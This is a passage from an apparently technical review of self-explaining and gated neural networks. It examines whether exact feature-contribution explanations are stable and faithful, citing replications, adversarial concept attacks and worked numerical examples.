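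*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calculates how far an input to a piecewise-linear network can move before the weights may change. For each unit, the method divides the size of the signal the unit receives by the length of that signal's gradient. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest border. In the small network at (3, 1), the two units give 2/√2 = 1.41 and 4/√2 = 2.83, so the weights are certain to stay the same within a radius of 1.41. At (2.01, 1.99) the radius is 0.014. Lee and colleagues then train the network to have large radii around its training examples. They stress that a stable gradient is different from a stable output. If the gradient is stable but large, a small step changes the prediction a lot while the explanation stays the same.

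### Concepts in place of pixels

Single pixels mean little to people, so the full design applies its weights to a small set of *concepts*, which another network computes from the input:

f(x) = w1(x)·h1(x) + … + wk(x)·hk(x)

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learn the concepts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They explain each concept to the user by showing the training images that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

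The stability condition now limits the change in the weights to L times the change in the concepts. The penalty becomes ‖∇f(x) − W(x)J(x)‖, where J(x) contains the rate at which each concept changes with each input feature. It measures the difference between the true gradient and the gradient the model would have if its weights were constant.

In all their experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a more complex network to compute the weights than to compute the concepts. They say they rely mainly on the weights for the model's capacity. The stability penalty limits how fast the weights may vary with the input, but the network that computes them stays as opaque as any other deep network.

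### What the original experiments measured

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola listed faithfulness and stability as separate requirements and tested each one. To test faithfulness, they removed features, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlated the drops with the relevance scores. They did this on small public datasets and compared their scores with those of LIME and SHAP, which both explain a trained model from outside.

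The way they removed features limits what their test can show. They set a feature's coefficient to zero and kept the other coefficients fixed, so the class score changes by exactly that feature's contribution, however the weights were computed. The test therefore does little more than confirm that the score is the sum of the contributions. Like Kadra and colleagues' measure of impact, it misses the feature's effect on the weights.

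In the stability experiments, adding slight noise to an image of a digit changed a conventional network's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, yet the explanations from existing methods changed considerably. A companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), includes a similar example with a photograph of a bull mastiff. An alteration almost invisible to people moved the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a remarkably different gradient map. Since gradients and dynamic weights are the same in ReLU networks, large image classifiers seem to have jumps like the one in the two-unit example.

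They then searched for the worst case near each input. Self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than every other method they tried. The search was also a tougher test of their own model, because they could follow its gradients directly to the worst neighbour. For the other methods they had to try neighbours one by one, with at most 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME.

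The ratio's weakness is that it depends on scale. *CoxSE* (2024), which applies self-explaining networks to patient survival data, notes that two models identical except for a scaling factor get different stability values, so it also measures the angle between explanations. Its self-explaining models were more stable than a deep survival model explained with SHAP. At very high penalties, however, the self-explaining models become linear, which makes them perfectly stable but no more flexible than the method they were meant to improve on.

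The reported loss of accuracy was small. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, λ = 1. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records with risk scores for reoffending, the self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. A moderate penalty often raised accuracy on the small datasets, probably because it discouraged overfitting. These tasks are easy, though. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for its size, but the B-cos networks in Section 2 reached 92% to 94% on the same images.

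### Replication and attack

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, four graduate students, including Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, report rebuilding the method from scratch because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. Their accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS were similar to the original ones. Accuracy again fell as the penalty rose, but the drop was "significantly larger than reported". They also struggled to find explanations that made sense, and the few they found were not typical. They caution that one failed replication doesn't invalidate the original results.

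The students attribute much of the problem to the concepts. A single concept may mix a digit's thickness with its roundness, and displaying the images that activate it most is an arbitrary way to show what it means. They replaced the autoencoder with one that encourages each concept to capture a single kind of variation. This helped somewhat, but the concepts still overlapped. They also point out that the weight alone can mislead, because a positive weight on a concept with a negative value lowers the score.

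Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and then attacked the concepts. They took an image of a 9 and searched for small pixel changes that would make its concept values resemble those of a 2 without changing the predicted class. The altered image still looks like a 9 and the network still classifies it as a 9, but the concept values in the explanation are close to those of a 2.

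The result held across the test set. The attack typically brought an image's concepts close to those of an image showing a different digit. The distance between them was smaller than the typical distance between an unaltered image's concepts and those of its nearest neighbour showing the same digit. Yet the weights hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to change as if the network were looking at a 2, and they do not settle why this did not happen.

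Their second target, PrototypeDL, shows this more clearly. It classifies an image by its distances to a set of learned example images, and the weights on these distances are the same for every input. For one unaltered image of a 2, the nearest of the 15 examples was a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the network still answered "2".

The stability measure misses this kind of attack because it divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts. If the concepts change a lot and the weights stay still, the ratio is close to zero and the model counts as very stable. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar limit on how fast the concepts may change with the input. Without one, the condition limits only the weights, which are half of the explanation. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*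 (2025) still uses the original three-part loss and adjusts stability through λ.

### Limiting the distance from a fixed linear model

Weights that change slowly can still change a lot between distant inputs. In the house model, the price per square metre falls by only 10 euros with each extra square metre, but it drops from 2,000 euros at 100 square metres to 1,000 at 200. Someone who asks why these two houses cost the same needs to know how the rate changes between them, and neither house's explanation includes this. One reviewer of the original paper raised a similar objection in a report that the conference made public (NIPS, 2018). The reviewer wrote that using a neural network for the coefficients "just moves the uninterpretability", and that the stability condition makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around each input.

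Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, avoid this problem by tying every input to the same coefficients. They start from a generalised linear model, the family in statistics that includes linear and logistic regression, and let a neural network ν correct its features:

η(x) = β0 + β1·(x1 + ν1(x)) + … + βn·(xn + νn(x))

The prediction depends on η, and the coefficients β are the same for every input. The user chooses an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of ν, which is the largest ratio of change in ν to change in x anywhere in the input space. If the bound is zero, the model is an ordinary generalised linear model. If it is below 1, each corrected feature always rises when the original feature rises and the others stay fixed. The gradient of η can differ from β by at most the Lipschitz constant times the size of β. This limit is guaranteed for all inputs, whereas the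 2018 penalty only encourages stability at the training examples.

How much the guarantee limits the model depends on the data. Splittgerber and colleagues first predicted the fuel consumption of 385 cars. They allowed a constant of up to 0.99, but the trained network's constant, calculated exactly afterwards, was only 0.522. The model still fitted held-out cars better than linear regression did, with a loss of 2.38 against 2.70. An unconstrained network learned a stronger interaction, which implied that eight-cylinder cars use less fuel than six-cylinder ones. The researchers find this suspicious, so the limit may have prevented an error here.

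A second dataset, with 40,849 patient records, was much less linear. The model's stroke predictions kept improving until the bound reached about 14, far above the level where the guarantee about rising features ends. In a model with a bound of 13.99, the original heart-disease variable accounted for only 54% of the variance of its corrected version, and the original hypertension variable accounted for 64% of the variance of its own. A bound of 1.16 gave a clear gain over logistic regression, so an analyst could stop there and accept a worse fit than a higher bound would give. Splittgerber and colleagues leave this choice to the user.

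Even a low constant limits the departure from the coefficients only as a group, so the departure can still be large relative to one small coefficient. In the cars model, the coefficient for acceleration is −1.31, while the largest coefficient is 4.82. With a constant of 0.522, a higher value for acceleration could still go with a higher prediction for some cars, despite the negative coefficient. Splittgerber and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to learn complex interactions can't in general guarantee the direction of a feature's effect on the prediction.

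*A Locally Adaptive Interpretable Regression* (Munkhdalai, Munkhdalai and Ryu, 2020) uses a different kind of limit. It fits an ordinary regression, then lets a neural network move each coefficient within its confidence interval, the range of values that the data make plausible. On a dataset on building energy use, this cut the typical error from 3.22 to 0.47. However, the paper's settings make the interval very wide, allowing shifts of more than four standard errors in either direction. The method also doesn't restrict how fast a coefficient changes as the input changes, only how far it can move, so two nearly identical buildings could receive coefficients from opposite ends of the range.

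### When the decision itself is abrupt

Some decisions change suddenly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether the second feature exceeds 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use completely different features. Correct explanations for the two inputs then have to differ, and *ExSum* concludes that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness". It treats stability as an aid to understanding, because people generalise more easily from explanations that vary slowly.

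Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept part of this. In the companion paper, they consider an image classifier that relies on the object and, unevenly, on background noise, and ask whether the explanation should include the noise. They think it probably should if the purpose is to trace an output back to its inputs exactly, for instance to debug the model. For understanding the model and the phenomenon it predicts, they want explanations to focus on the stable aspects, and perhaps to be even more stable than the model. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is closer to the first purpose, since an auditor who suspects that a classifier reacts to noise needs an explanation that includes the unstable aspects.

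Stability alone is also easy to obtain. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues observe in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes is the least sensitive to changes in the input, but is vacuous. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) therefore multiplies a score for stability by a score for sensitivity.

The objection applies very differently to smoothing the explanation of a finished model and to training a smoother model. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model. A stable model gets stable explanations without losing faithfulness, but smoothing the explanations of an unstable model can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian proved this loss for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over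 many noisy copies of the input. On the tree, this averaging would blend the two branches near 3 and produce a rule that the tree never uses.

Self-explaining networks and LiD-GLM change the model instead. The model actually uses the weights or coefficients they give as explanations, so keeping these stable doesn't make the explanation false, but it does lower accuracy wherever the task needs abrupt decisions. This is a good answer to the objection that such explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing network. Judging by the stroke data, the loss of accuracy can also be large in medicine, where people would most like to have such explanations.

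In the version with concepts, an abrupt rule can also satisfy the stability condition. Suppose one concept is 1 if the second feature exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. As the feature goes from 2.99 to 3.01, this concept changes from 0 to 1, and because the condition measures change in concepts, it permits the weights to jump by as much as L. The model can then behave exactly like the tree and still count as stable. Its explanation lists the concept as present or absent but does not include the threshold of 3.

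## The view that the decision is made in computing the weights

Suppose a lender's model uses two features. The first, x1, only records that the form is complete, so it is 1 for every applicant. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant has ever missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The model's dynamic weights are (2 − 3·x2, 0), and the lender grants a loan if the output is positive.

| Missed a payment | Input | Dynamic weights | Contributions | Output | Loan |
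|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 | yes |
| yes | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 and 0 | −1 | no |

The contributions add up to the output in both rows, so the explanation is exact. But x2 alone decides who gets a loan, and its contribution is always zero. A rejected applicant who asked why would be told that their complete form counted against them.

The stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would catch this model. The output is 2x1 − 3x1x2, so its gradient with respect to x2 is −3, while the dynamic weight is 0, and the penalty measures this difference. However, a ReLU network without biases can treat the same applicants in the same way and escape the penalty:

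f(x1, x2) = 2·relu(x1) − 3·relu(3x2 − x1) + 3·relu(3x2 − 2x1)

At (1, 0) only the first unit is on, and the weights are (2, 0). At (1, 1) all three units are on, and the x2 coefficients of −9 and +9 cancel, leaving weights of (−1, 0). As in any such network, the gradient equals the dynamic weights, so the penalty is zero. The weights are also stable, staying the same within 0.27 of either applicant. The output falls from 2 to −1 as x2 rises from 1/3 to 2/3, a range that contains no applicants.

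Both models are invented, and they show only that an exact sum can leave out the whole basis of a decision. The third position is that trained networks work in much the same way, with most of the decision made while the network computes W(x) and the weighted sum doing little more than reading out the result.

### Splitting the path sum in two

The evidence comes from the path sum in Section 1, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh split into two lists with one entry per path. The *neural path value*, v, contains the product of the weights along each path and is the same for every input. For each path, the *neural path feature*, φ(x), contains the value of the input feature where the path starts if every gate on the path is open, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the output, f(x) = φ(x)·v.

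The lender's ReLU network has six paths:

| Path | Path value | Path feature at (1, 0) | Path feature at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, first unit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, second unit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, third unit | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, first unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, second unit | −9 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, third unit | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The path values are the same for both applicants, so the difference between 2 and −1 comes entirely from the path features. These combine the gates with the raw input, and it is impossible to tell from the algebra which of the two matters more. In an ordinary network, the path values and path features are also hard to study separately, because the same trained weights determine both the path values and the gates.

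Lakshminarayanan and Singh therefore built the *deep gated network*, which consists of two networks of the same shape. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network. The weight network, which makes the prediction, has no ReLUs. Instead, each of its units multiplies its weighted sum by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gating network. This lets researchers freeze the gates and train only the weights.

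### How much accuracy the gates carry

In the main experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained an ordinary network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 to 80.32% accuracy. They copied it into the gating network, froze it, and trained a weight network from random starting weights, which gave 79.68%. When the frozen gates came from an untrained network, accuracy was only 67.09%. They concluded that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates".

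Their other set-ups vary more. The last column of this table gives the share of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network that the learned gates closed:

| Network and training method | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional with pooling, Adam, CIFAR-10 | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |
| Convolutional with pooling, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
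| Convolutional without pooling, Adam, CIFAR-10 | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| Convolutional without pooling, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| Fully connected, Adam, MNIST | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |

Adam and SGD are standard training procedures. Pooling here means averaging each type of signal over the whole image. The learned gates account for most of the gap in four of the five rows and about half of it in the fifth.

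The gates also keep improving throughout training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh saved a network six times during 60 passes through the training images and trained a new weight network on each set of gates. Accuracy rose steadily, from 72% with the gates saved after 10 passes to 79.43% with those saved after 60.

These results do not fully support the phrase "stored in the gates". The new weight network trained on all the labelled images again, so it could relearn whatever the old weights had contained. The experiment shows that good gates are enough to relearn good weights. Measuring how much the weights contain on their own would require keeping the learned weights and replacing the gates, which none of the paper's four configurations does.

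### Replacing the image with a constant

In these experiments the weight network still received the image. In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) instead gave it the number 1 in place of every pixel value, while the gating network continued to receive the image. They found no significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy also hardly changed when they shuffled the layers so that, for example, the gates computed in the first layer controlled the third layer of the weight network.

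Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, give figures for gating networks that they had trained in advance:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Gated, image as input | Gated, constant input | Gated, constant input, shuffled layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
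| Convolutional, 4 layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

With a constant input, the path feature of every open path is 1, so the output is the sum of the path values of the open paths. The image affects the output only by opening and closing gates. The lender's ReLU network also passes this test. If both features are replaced with ones after the gates are set, the open paths still add up to 2 for one applicant and −1 for the other.

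A 2020 proof by Lakshminarayanan and Singh gives a reason to expect the result, at least for very wide networks. They showed that training the weights of such a network with its gates fixed amounts to a *kernel method*, which classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. The similarity of two images is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of their path features. In a fully connected network, this equals the inner product of the two images times the number of paths from any one pixel that are open for both.

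The number of shared paths is a product with one factor per layer. If two images share 60 open gates in each of four layers, they share 60 × 60 × 60 × 60, or about 13 million, open paths from each pixel. If they share only 30 per layer, they share 810,000 paths, one-sixteenth as many. A constant input removes the inner product of the images but keeps the count of shared paths. Shuffling the layers doesn't change the count, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

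In such a network, the output is exactly W(x) times a list of ones, so the contribution at each pixel is its weight times 1, whatever the pixel's colour. Multiplying the weights by the actual image would give contributions that don't add up to the output. In a convolutional network the contributions still have positions, and they may well be largest around the object, because the gates there respond to it. A viewer could easily take such a map as a record of what the network used from each pixel, although every weight was multiplied by the same number.

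An ordinary network multiplies its weights by the image, so its contributions are not empty in this way. But the gating networks in the table are ordinary ReLU classifiers, so the on-or-off pattern of a normally trained ResNet-110 is enough to classify 93.9% of the test images correctly without any pixel values in the sum. This doesn't establish that the ordinary network relies on the pattern to the same extent. A pattern across so many gates contains detailed information about the image, and the signals passing through the gates may carry much of the same information.

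### Reading the gates instead

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that people should study the gates rather than look for interpretability in the weight network. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) repeats this conclusion but points out that the gating network is itself non-linear and so just as hard to interpret.

The proposed solution is the *deep linearly gated network*, in which the gating network has no ReLUs. Each gate then tests whether a weighted sum of the pixels is positive, using the same weights for every image. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) describes such a network as a mixture of experts, in which each path is a simple linear expert. One set of parameters chooses the experts for an input, and a separate set makes the prediction.

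The network loses some accuracy when its gates are linear. The version built on VGG-16 reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 61.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.6% and 73.4% for an ordinary VGG-16. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added max-pooling, a non-linear step that keeps only the largest signal in each small patch, accuracy rose to 92.1% and 69.1%.

For the lender's network, an explanation based on the gates would be much better than the contributions. It would list the tests "is 3x2 greater than x1?" and "is 3x2 greater than 2x1?", which clearly show that x2 matters. But the list grows quickly with the size of the network. A linearly gated version of the small MNIST network, with four layers of 128 units, would have 512 tests with 784 coefficients each, or about 400,000 numbers. The reader would also need to know how the weight network combines the 512 answers. Although linear gates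 make each test simple, nobody could take in the full explanation.

### What random gates can do

A network with random gates reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 96% on MNIST. It should have performed badly if gates held nearly everything a network learns.

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, had already studied random gates in networks with one hidden layer. Their *gated linear unit* has one weight vector, u, for the gate and another, w, for the value. It outputs w·x if u·x is at least zero, and zero otherwise. They chose every u at random and trained only the w's. The network is then a linear model on a longer input, which has a copy of x for each unit whose gate is open and zeros for each unit whose gate is closed.

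These gated networks did slightly worse than ReLU networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In memorising random labels with too few units, a gated network needed about twice as many units as a ReLU network to do equally well. Both kinds failed completely on parity, the task of telling whether the number of −1s among 100 inputs is even. Fiat and colleagues see the gated network as a simplified model for theory and don't claim that it behaves like a ReLU network in general.

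These results are good evidence against the claim that training stores everything in the gates, since networks with trained weights and untrained gates still do well. They are weaker evidence that contributions are faithful, because random gates still open and close depending on the input, so the weight computation still affects every output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks with no gates at all, which reached only 31% to 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but random gates seem to add about 30 percentage points to what a fixed linear model can do, and training the gates adds about 13 more. Contributions leave out how the gates were set, whether the gates are random or trained.

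### When the same weights set the gate and the value

A better reply is that the deep gated network separates the gate from the value, so the weights that open a gate may be unrelated to the weights that the gate lets through. In ReLU and B-cos units, one weight vector sets both the gate and the value (Section 2), so the features that open the gate also appear in the unit's output. Contributions could therefore be uninformative in a deep gated network and still be informative in an ordinary one.

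This reply holds for open units but not for closed ones, which drop out of the sum. At (1, 3) in the small network from Section 1, for example, x2 switches the first unit off, but the contributions do not show this. The reply also requires that the terms not cancel when the paths are added up. Every unit in the lender's ReLU network uses the same weights for its gate and its value, yet x2's contribution is still zero. Such exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but someone could train a network to produce it.

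Ordinary training can still produce networks in which much of the computation lies in choosing the weights. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, compared ReLU networks with gated linear networks whose gates they set by hand. In one task with four examples, the right answer depended on whether the first two features agreed. A third feature also separated the two classes, with a gap of 2Δ between them, so a single linear rule could solve the task for any Δ above zero.

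Jarvis and colleagues considered two ways of setting the gates, with a linear model for each class or with one for each example. An ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned at the same rate as whichever was faster. Below Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, the version with a model for each example was faster, so the network stopped using one model per class well before the task required it.

The following network solves the task with Δ = 0, if the output should be 1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ:

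f(x1, x2) = ½·[relu(x1 + x2) + relu(−x1 − x2) − relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x2 − x1)]

At (1, 1) the contributions are 0.5 and 0.5, and at (1, −1) they are −0.5 and −0.5. Both features correctly receive equal credit. But the contribution of x1 changes sign even though x1 has the same value in both examples, and neither explanation shows that the network compares the two features. The comparison happens in the gates, even though each unit uses the same weights for its gate and its value.

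In a larger task, the network received an object and one of three contexts and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied in only one context. Jarvis and colleagues found that the ReLU network behaved like a combination of four linear modules. The context-specific modules were each active in only two of the three contexts, so much of the context's effect came from selecting modules. This is like the lender's model, but milder. The tasks are small and artificial, but the networks are ordinary ones that nobody designed to separate gates from weights.

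### Gates in larger and newer networks

The 2020 experiments used small networks. The follow-up with VGG-16 and ResNet-110 partly addresses this objection, but only for the small images of CIFAR-10. Newer work covers more architectures, but its measurements are less direct.

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, tracked gates and weights while training 18 combinations of model and dataset, including language models and vision transformers. After each batch of training examples, they recorded how many gates had flipped and how far the weights had moved, and scaled each record to its own range. The gates settled earlier than the weights in every case except a fully connected network trained on MNIST. The average ratio was 3.85, with a range from 1.05 for a small network to 12 for GPT-2. The researchers used ReLUs even in models that normally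 have smoother units, so that each gate was clearly on or off.

Training therefore seems to fix which gates open for which inputs fairly early and then adjust the weights. The later changes to the gates still appear to matter, since in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's saved networks, gates from late in training gave much better accuracy than early ones.

An overlapping group, Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025), put the separation to practical use in *GLAI*. They train a small ReLU network briefly, freeze its gates, remove the paths that matter least, and then train an independent weight for each remaining path. The result matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks with as many parameters and trained 1.92 times faster on average. Gates from a short training run can thus support full accuracy. However, they use the method mainly for the final layers on top of another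 trained network, where the inputs are already highly processed. They also describe the gates and the path weights as two kinds of knowledge, and the second stage of their method trains the path weights.

Current language models have made separate gates normal. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, a smooth version of the gated linear unit. As Tajima, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Gated Linear Unit*, explain, such units have separate weight matrices for the gate and the value. For a signal x, the layer computes

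output = Wdown(g ⊙ u), with g = σ(Wgate x) and u = Wup x

where σ is a smooth non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The reply that one weight vector does both jobs therefore doesn't apply to these layers, which come in addition to attention, another mechanism that computes weights from the input. But the value u still depends on the input, unlike in the constant-input experiment, so it remains open how much the gate does.

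In one direct test, the value mattered more than the gate. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines small language models in which an internal signal separates true statements from false ones and then fades over a range of layers. The paper looks for the cause by freezing either the gate or the value at its average over a pair of statements while letting the other vary. In every model that has both, freezing the value restored two to eight times more of the signal than freezing the gate. The paper reports that this contradicts its earlier hypothesis that the gate was responsible. However, freezing the gate before its non-linear step instead of after it reverses the sign of the result.

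This is evidence, from the type of unit that current language models use, against a general claim that gates determine nearly all of the output. However, it concerns only one internal signal, and the models were small. The value in a given layer also depends on what the gates and attention in earlier layers let through, so a result about one range of layers doesn't establish how much of the final output depends on the weight computation as a whole.

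## Many different exact sums for the same output

The gated units in current language models multiply two signals that both depend on the input. The simplest function of this kind is f(x1, x2) = x1·x2. Suppose x1 is the hours someone works and x2 is their hourly wage, so working two hours at 3 euros an hour earns 6 euros. If the wage is the weight on hours, the dynamic weights are (3, 0) and the contributions are 6 and 0. If the hours are the weight on the wage, the weights are (0, 2) and the contributions are 0 and 6. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1.5, 1), with contributions of 3 and 3.

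All three sums are exact for any numbers, but the contribution of the hours is completely different in each. Exactness alone is therefore not a reason to prefer one of them.

### How little exactness rules out

For a given input, an exact explanation has to satisfy one equation, W(x)x = f(x), with as many unknown weights as there are features. Adding any vector at right angles to x to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because its product with x is zero. In the pay example, (−3, 2) is at right angles to (2, 3), so adding it to the weights (3, 0) gives (0, 2), which produces the same output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the weights can change in 783 independent directions without affecting the output.

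If no feature is zero, any list of numbers, one per feature, that adds up to the output is an exact list of contributions, because dividing each number by its feature gives the weight that produces it.

One exact choice is available for every function and every input other than zero:

W(x) = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²

Multiplying this by x gives f(x) again. Each feature's share of the output is then proportional to its squared value, so the hours contribute 1.85 euros and the wage 4.15. In an image classifier, the contributions for every class would form the same map of squared pixel values, differing only in scale and sign. Anyone could compute this map from the image and the network's output, without knowing anything else about the network.

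### Four explanations of one B-cos unit

At the input (3, 4), the B-cos unit from Section 2 with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 outputs 1.8, and it has dynamic weights of (0.6, 0) and a gradient of (0.984, −0.288). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2.952 and −1.152, which also sum to 1.8. The gradient and the dynamic weights differ by (0.384, −0.288), which is at right angles to the input.

The gradient's sum is exact because of Euler's theorem for functions that scale with their input. Suppose that f(ax) = a·f(x) for every positive number a. Differentiating both sides with respect to a, and then setting a to 1, gives

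x1·∂f/∂x1 + x2·∂f/∂x2 + … + xn·∂f/∂xn = f(x)

The B-cos unit scales in this way because lengthening the input doesn't change the cosine. At (6, 8), for example, it outputs 3.6. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) states the general version. If f(ax) = a^k·f(x), then multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives k times the output. For the product x1·x2, k is 2. Its gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2), so the contributions are 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output of 6.

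The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives another exact sum. It adds the features to an all-zero input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every order. Adding x1 first raises the unit's output from 0 to 3, and adding x2 then lowers it to 1.8. In the opposite order, x2 changes nothing and x1 raises the output to 1.8. The averages are 2.4 for x1 and −0.6 for x2.

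| Choice of weights | Weights at (3, 4) | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos dynamic weights | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.952 | −1.152 |
| Shapley value | (0.8, −0.15) | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| f(x)·x / ‖x‖² | (0.216, 0.288) | 0.648 | 1.152 |

The contribution of x2 can thus be zero, negative or positive, depending on the exact sum chosen. Setting x2 to 0 raises the output by 1.2 (Section 2), which corresponds to a contribution of −1.2. The gradient's figure of −1.152 is close to this, while the B-cos figure is 0. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 1.8, which is exactly its B-cos contribution. No exact sum can match both removals, because 1.8 and −1.2 add up to 0.6 rather than to the output.

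*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes the same disagreement in concept-based explanations. It compares adding one concept to an empty input, removing one from the full input, and multiplying the gradient by the concept's value. The three methods agree when the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. Otherwise they may differ, and their totals may not equal the output.

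*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes dividing up a prediction from the causal question of what an intervention would change, and warns that people often misinterpret explanations by confusing the two. One could therefore defend the zero for x2 by replying that a contribution isn't meant to forecast the effect of removing a feature. But this gives no reason to prefer zero to −1.152, which divides up the same prediction just as exactly.

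### Following the architecture

Böhle and colleagues use the formula of a B-cos network to separate the weights from the input. Each unit multiplies a cosine factor by a weighted sum, so they hold the factor fixed and treat the weighted sum as the linear part. This gives one definite answer for a given formula, but many formulas can describe the same function, and the method assumes that the chosen one divides the computation in the right place.

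The lender's first model in Section 4 computes 2x1 − 3x1x2, where x1 records a complete form and x2 a missed payment. Its dynamic weights are (2 − 3x2, 0). Another lender could build a model with the weights (2, −3x1), which gives the same output for every input. For an applicant with a complete form and a missed payment, the contributions are −1 and 0 in the first model and 2 and −3 in the second. Both lenders refuse the loan and can provide an exact explanation, but only the second lender's explanation gives the missed payment a nonzero contribution.

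Two B-cos networks can differ in the same way. A single unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 1 simply outputs x1. The following network, built by hand from three units with B = 3 and a linear final layer, also outputs x1. The table shows its calculation for the input (3, 4):

| Unit's weight vector | Cosine | Unit's output | Final-layer weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.667 | 0.720 |
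| (0.707, 0.707) | 0.990 | 4.851 | 0.471 | 2.287 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | −0.141 | −0.014 | 0.471 | −0.007 |

The products add up to 3. The result is x1 for every other input too, because the three terms are ⅔x1³, ⅙(x1 + x2)³ and ⅙(x1 − x2)³, each divided by ‖x‖², and their numerators add up to x1·‖x‖². The single unit's contributions at (3, 4) are 3 and 0. The three-unit network has dynamic weights of (0.573, 0.32) and contributions of 1.72 and 1.28, so x2 gets more than 40% of the credit for an output that does not depend on it.

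*SIC* (2025), which presents an image classifier built on B-cos networks, includes a proof that this cannot happen. The proof assumes that the dynamic weights are fixed while an input is being explained, and concludes that if W1(x)x = W2(x)x for every x, then W1(x) and W2(x) must be equal. This is correct for constant weights, because different inputs give enough equations to determine them. When the weights vary with the input, each input gives only one equation for its own weights, and the three-unit network is a counterexample. *SIC* also claims that if changing one feature changes the output, that feature's contribution is non-zero for at least one of the two inputs. But in the unit from the previous section, x2 contributes 0 at both (3, 4) and (3, 0), while the output changes from 1.8 to 3.

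Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation, which they called *implementation invariance*. They argue that a large network can often represent one function with several sets of parameters, and that the starting point of training may decide which set it reaches. They consider it undesirable for explanations to vary for such reasons.

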